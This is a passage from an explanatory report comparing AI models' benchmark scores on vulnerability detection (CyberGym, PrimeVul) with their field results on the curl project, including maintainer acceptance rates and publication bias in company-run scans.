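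Field results are worse than benchmark scores in some respects. Mythos Preview solved 83% of CyberGym's tasks, but curl's maintainers accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities it claimed to find in their code. The two results measure different abilities. In curl, the model had no vulnerability descriptions to guide it, many tools had already searched the code, and every wrong claim counted against it. Still, someone who knew only the CyberGym score would have expected a much better result in curl.

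The field results are better than one would expect from the older tests. Leading models of 2025 and 2026 got 7–18% of PrimeVul's pairs right, and many models did no better than guessing on similar pairs. AI reports to curl were mostly noise in 2025, which is consistent with those scores, but Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. The unplanned finds in the AI Cyber Challenge and the decade-old bugs in the CVE records also show more ability than the paired scores would suggest.

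This is partly because an agent can read the calling code and run the program, and partly because it doesn't have to give an answer for every function. A paired test requires one, even for functions that nobody could judge in isolation. An agent searching a project can report the five cases it is surest of and ignore thousands of others. This raises its precision, but nobody can count the flaws it passed over.

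The companies that run these scans choose the targets and usually decide which results to publish. A scan that found nothing, or produced only false reports, may never be published, so published precision rates are probably somewhat higher than a typical user would get. curl's results are less affected because the maintainers judged every claimed vulnerability and published the rejections too. But curl is a single, unusually well-tested project, and a team scanning its code for the first time would probably find many more flaws worth fixing.
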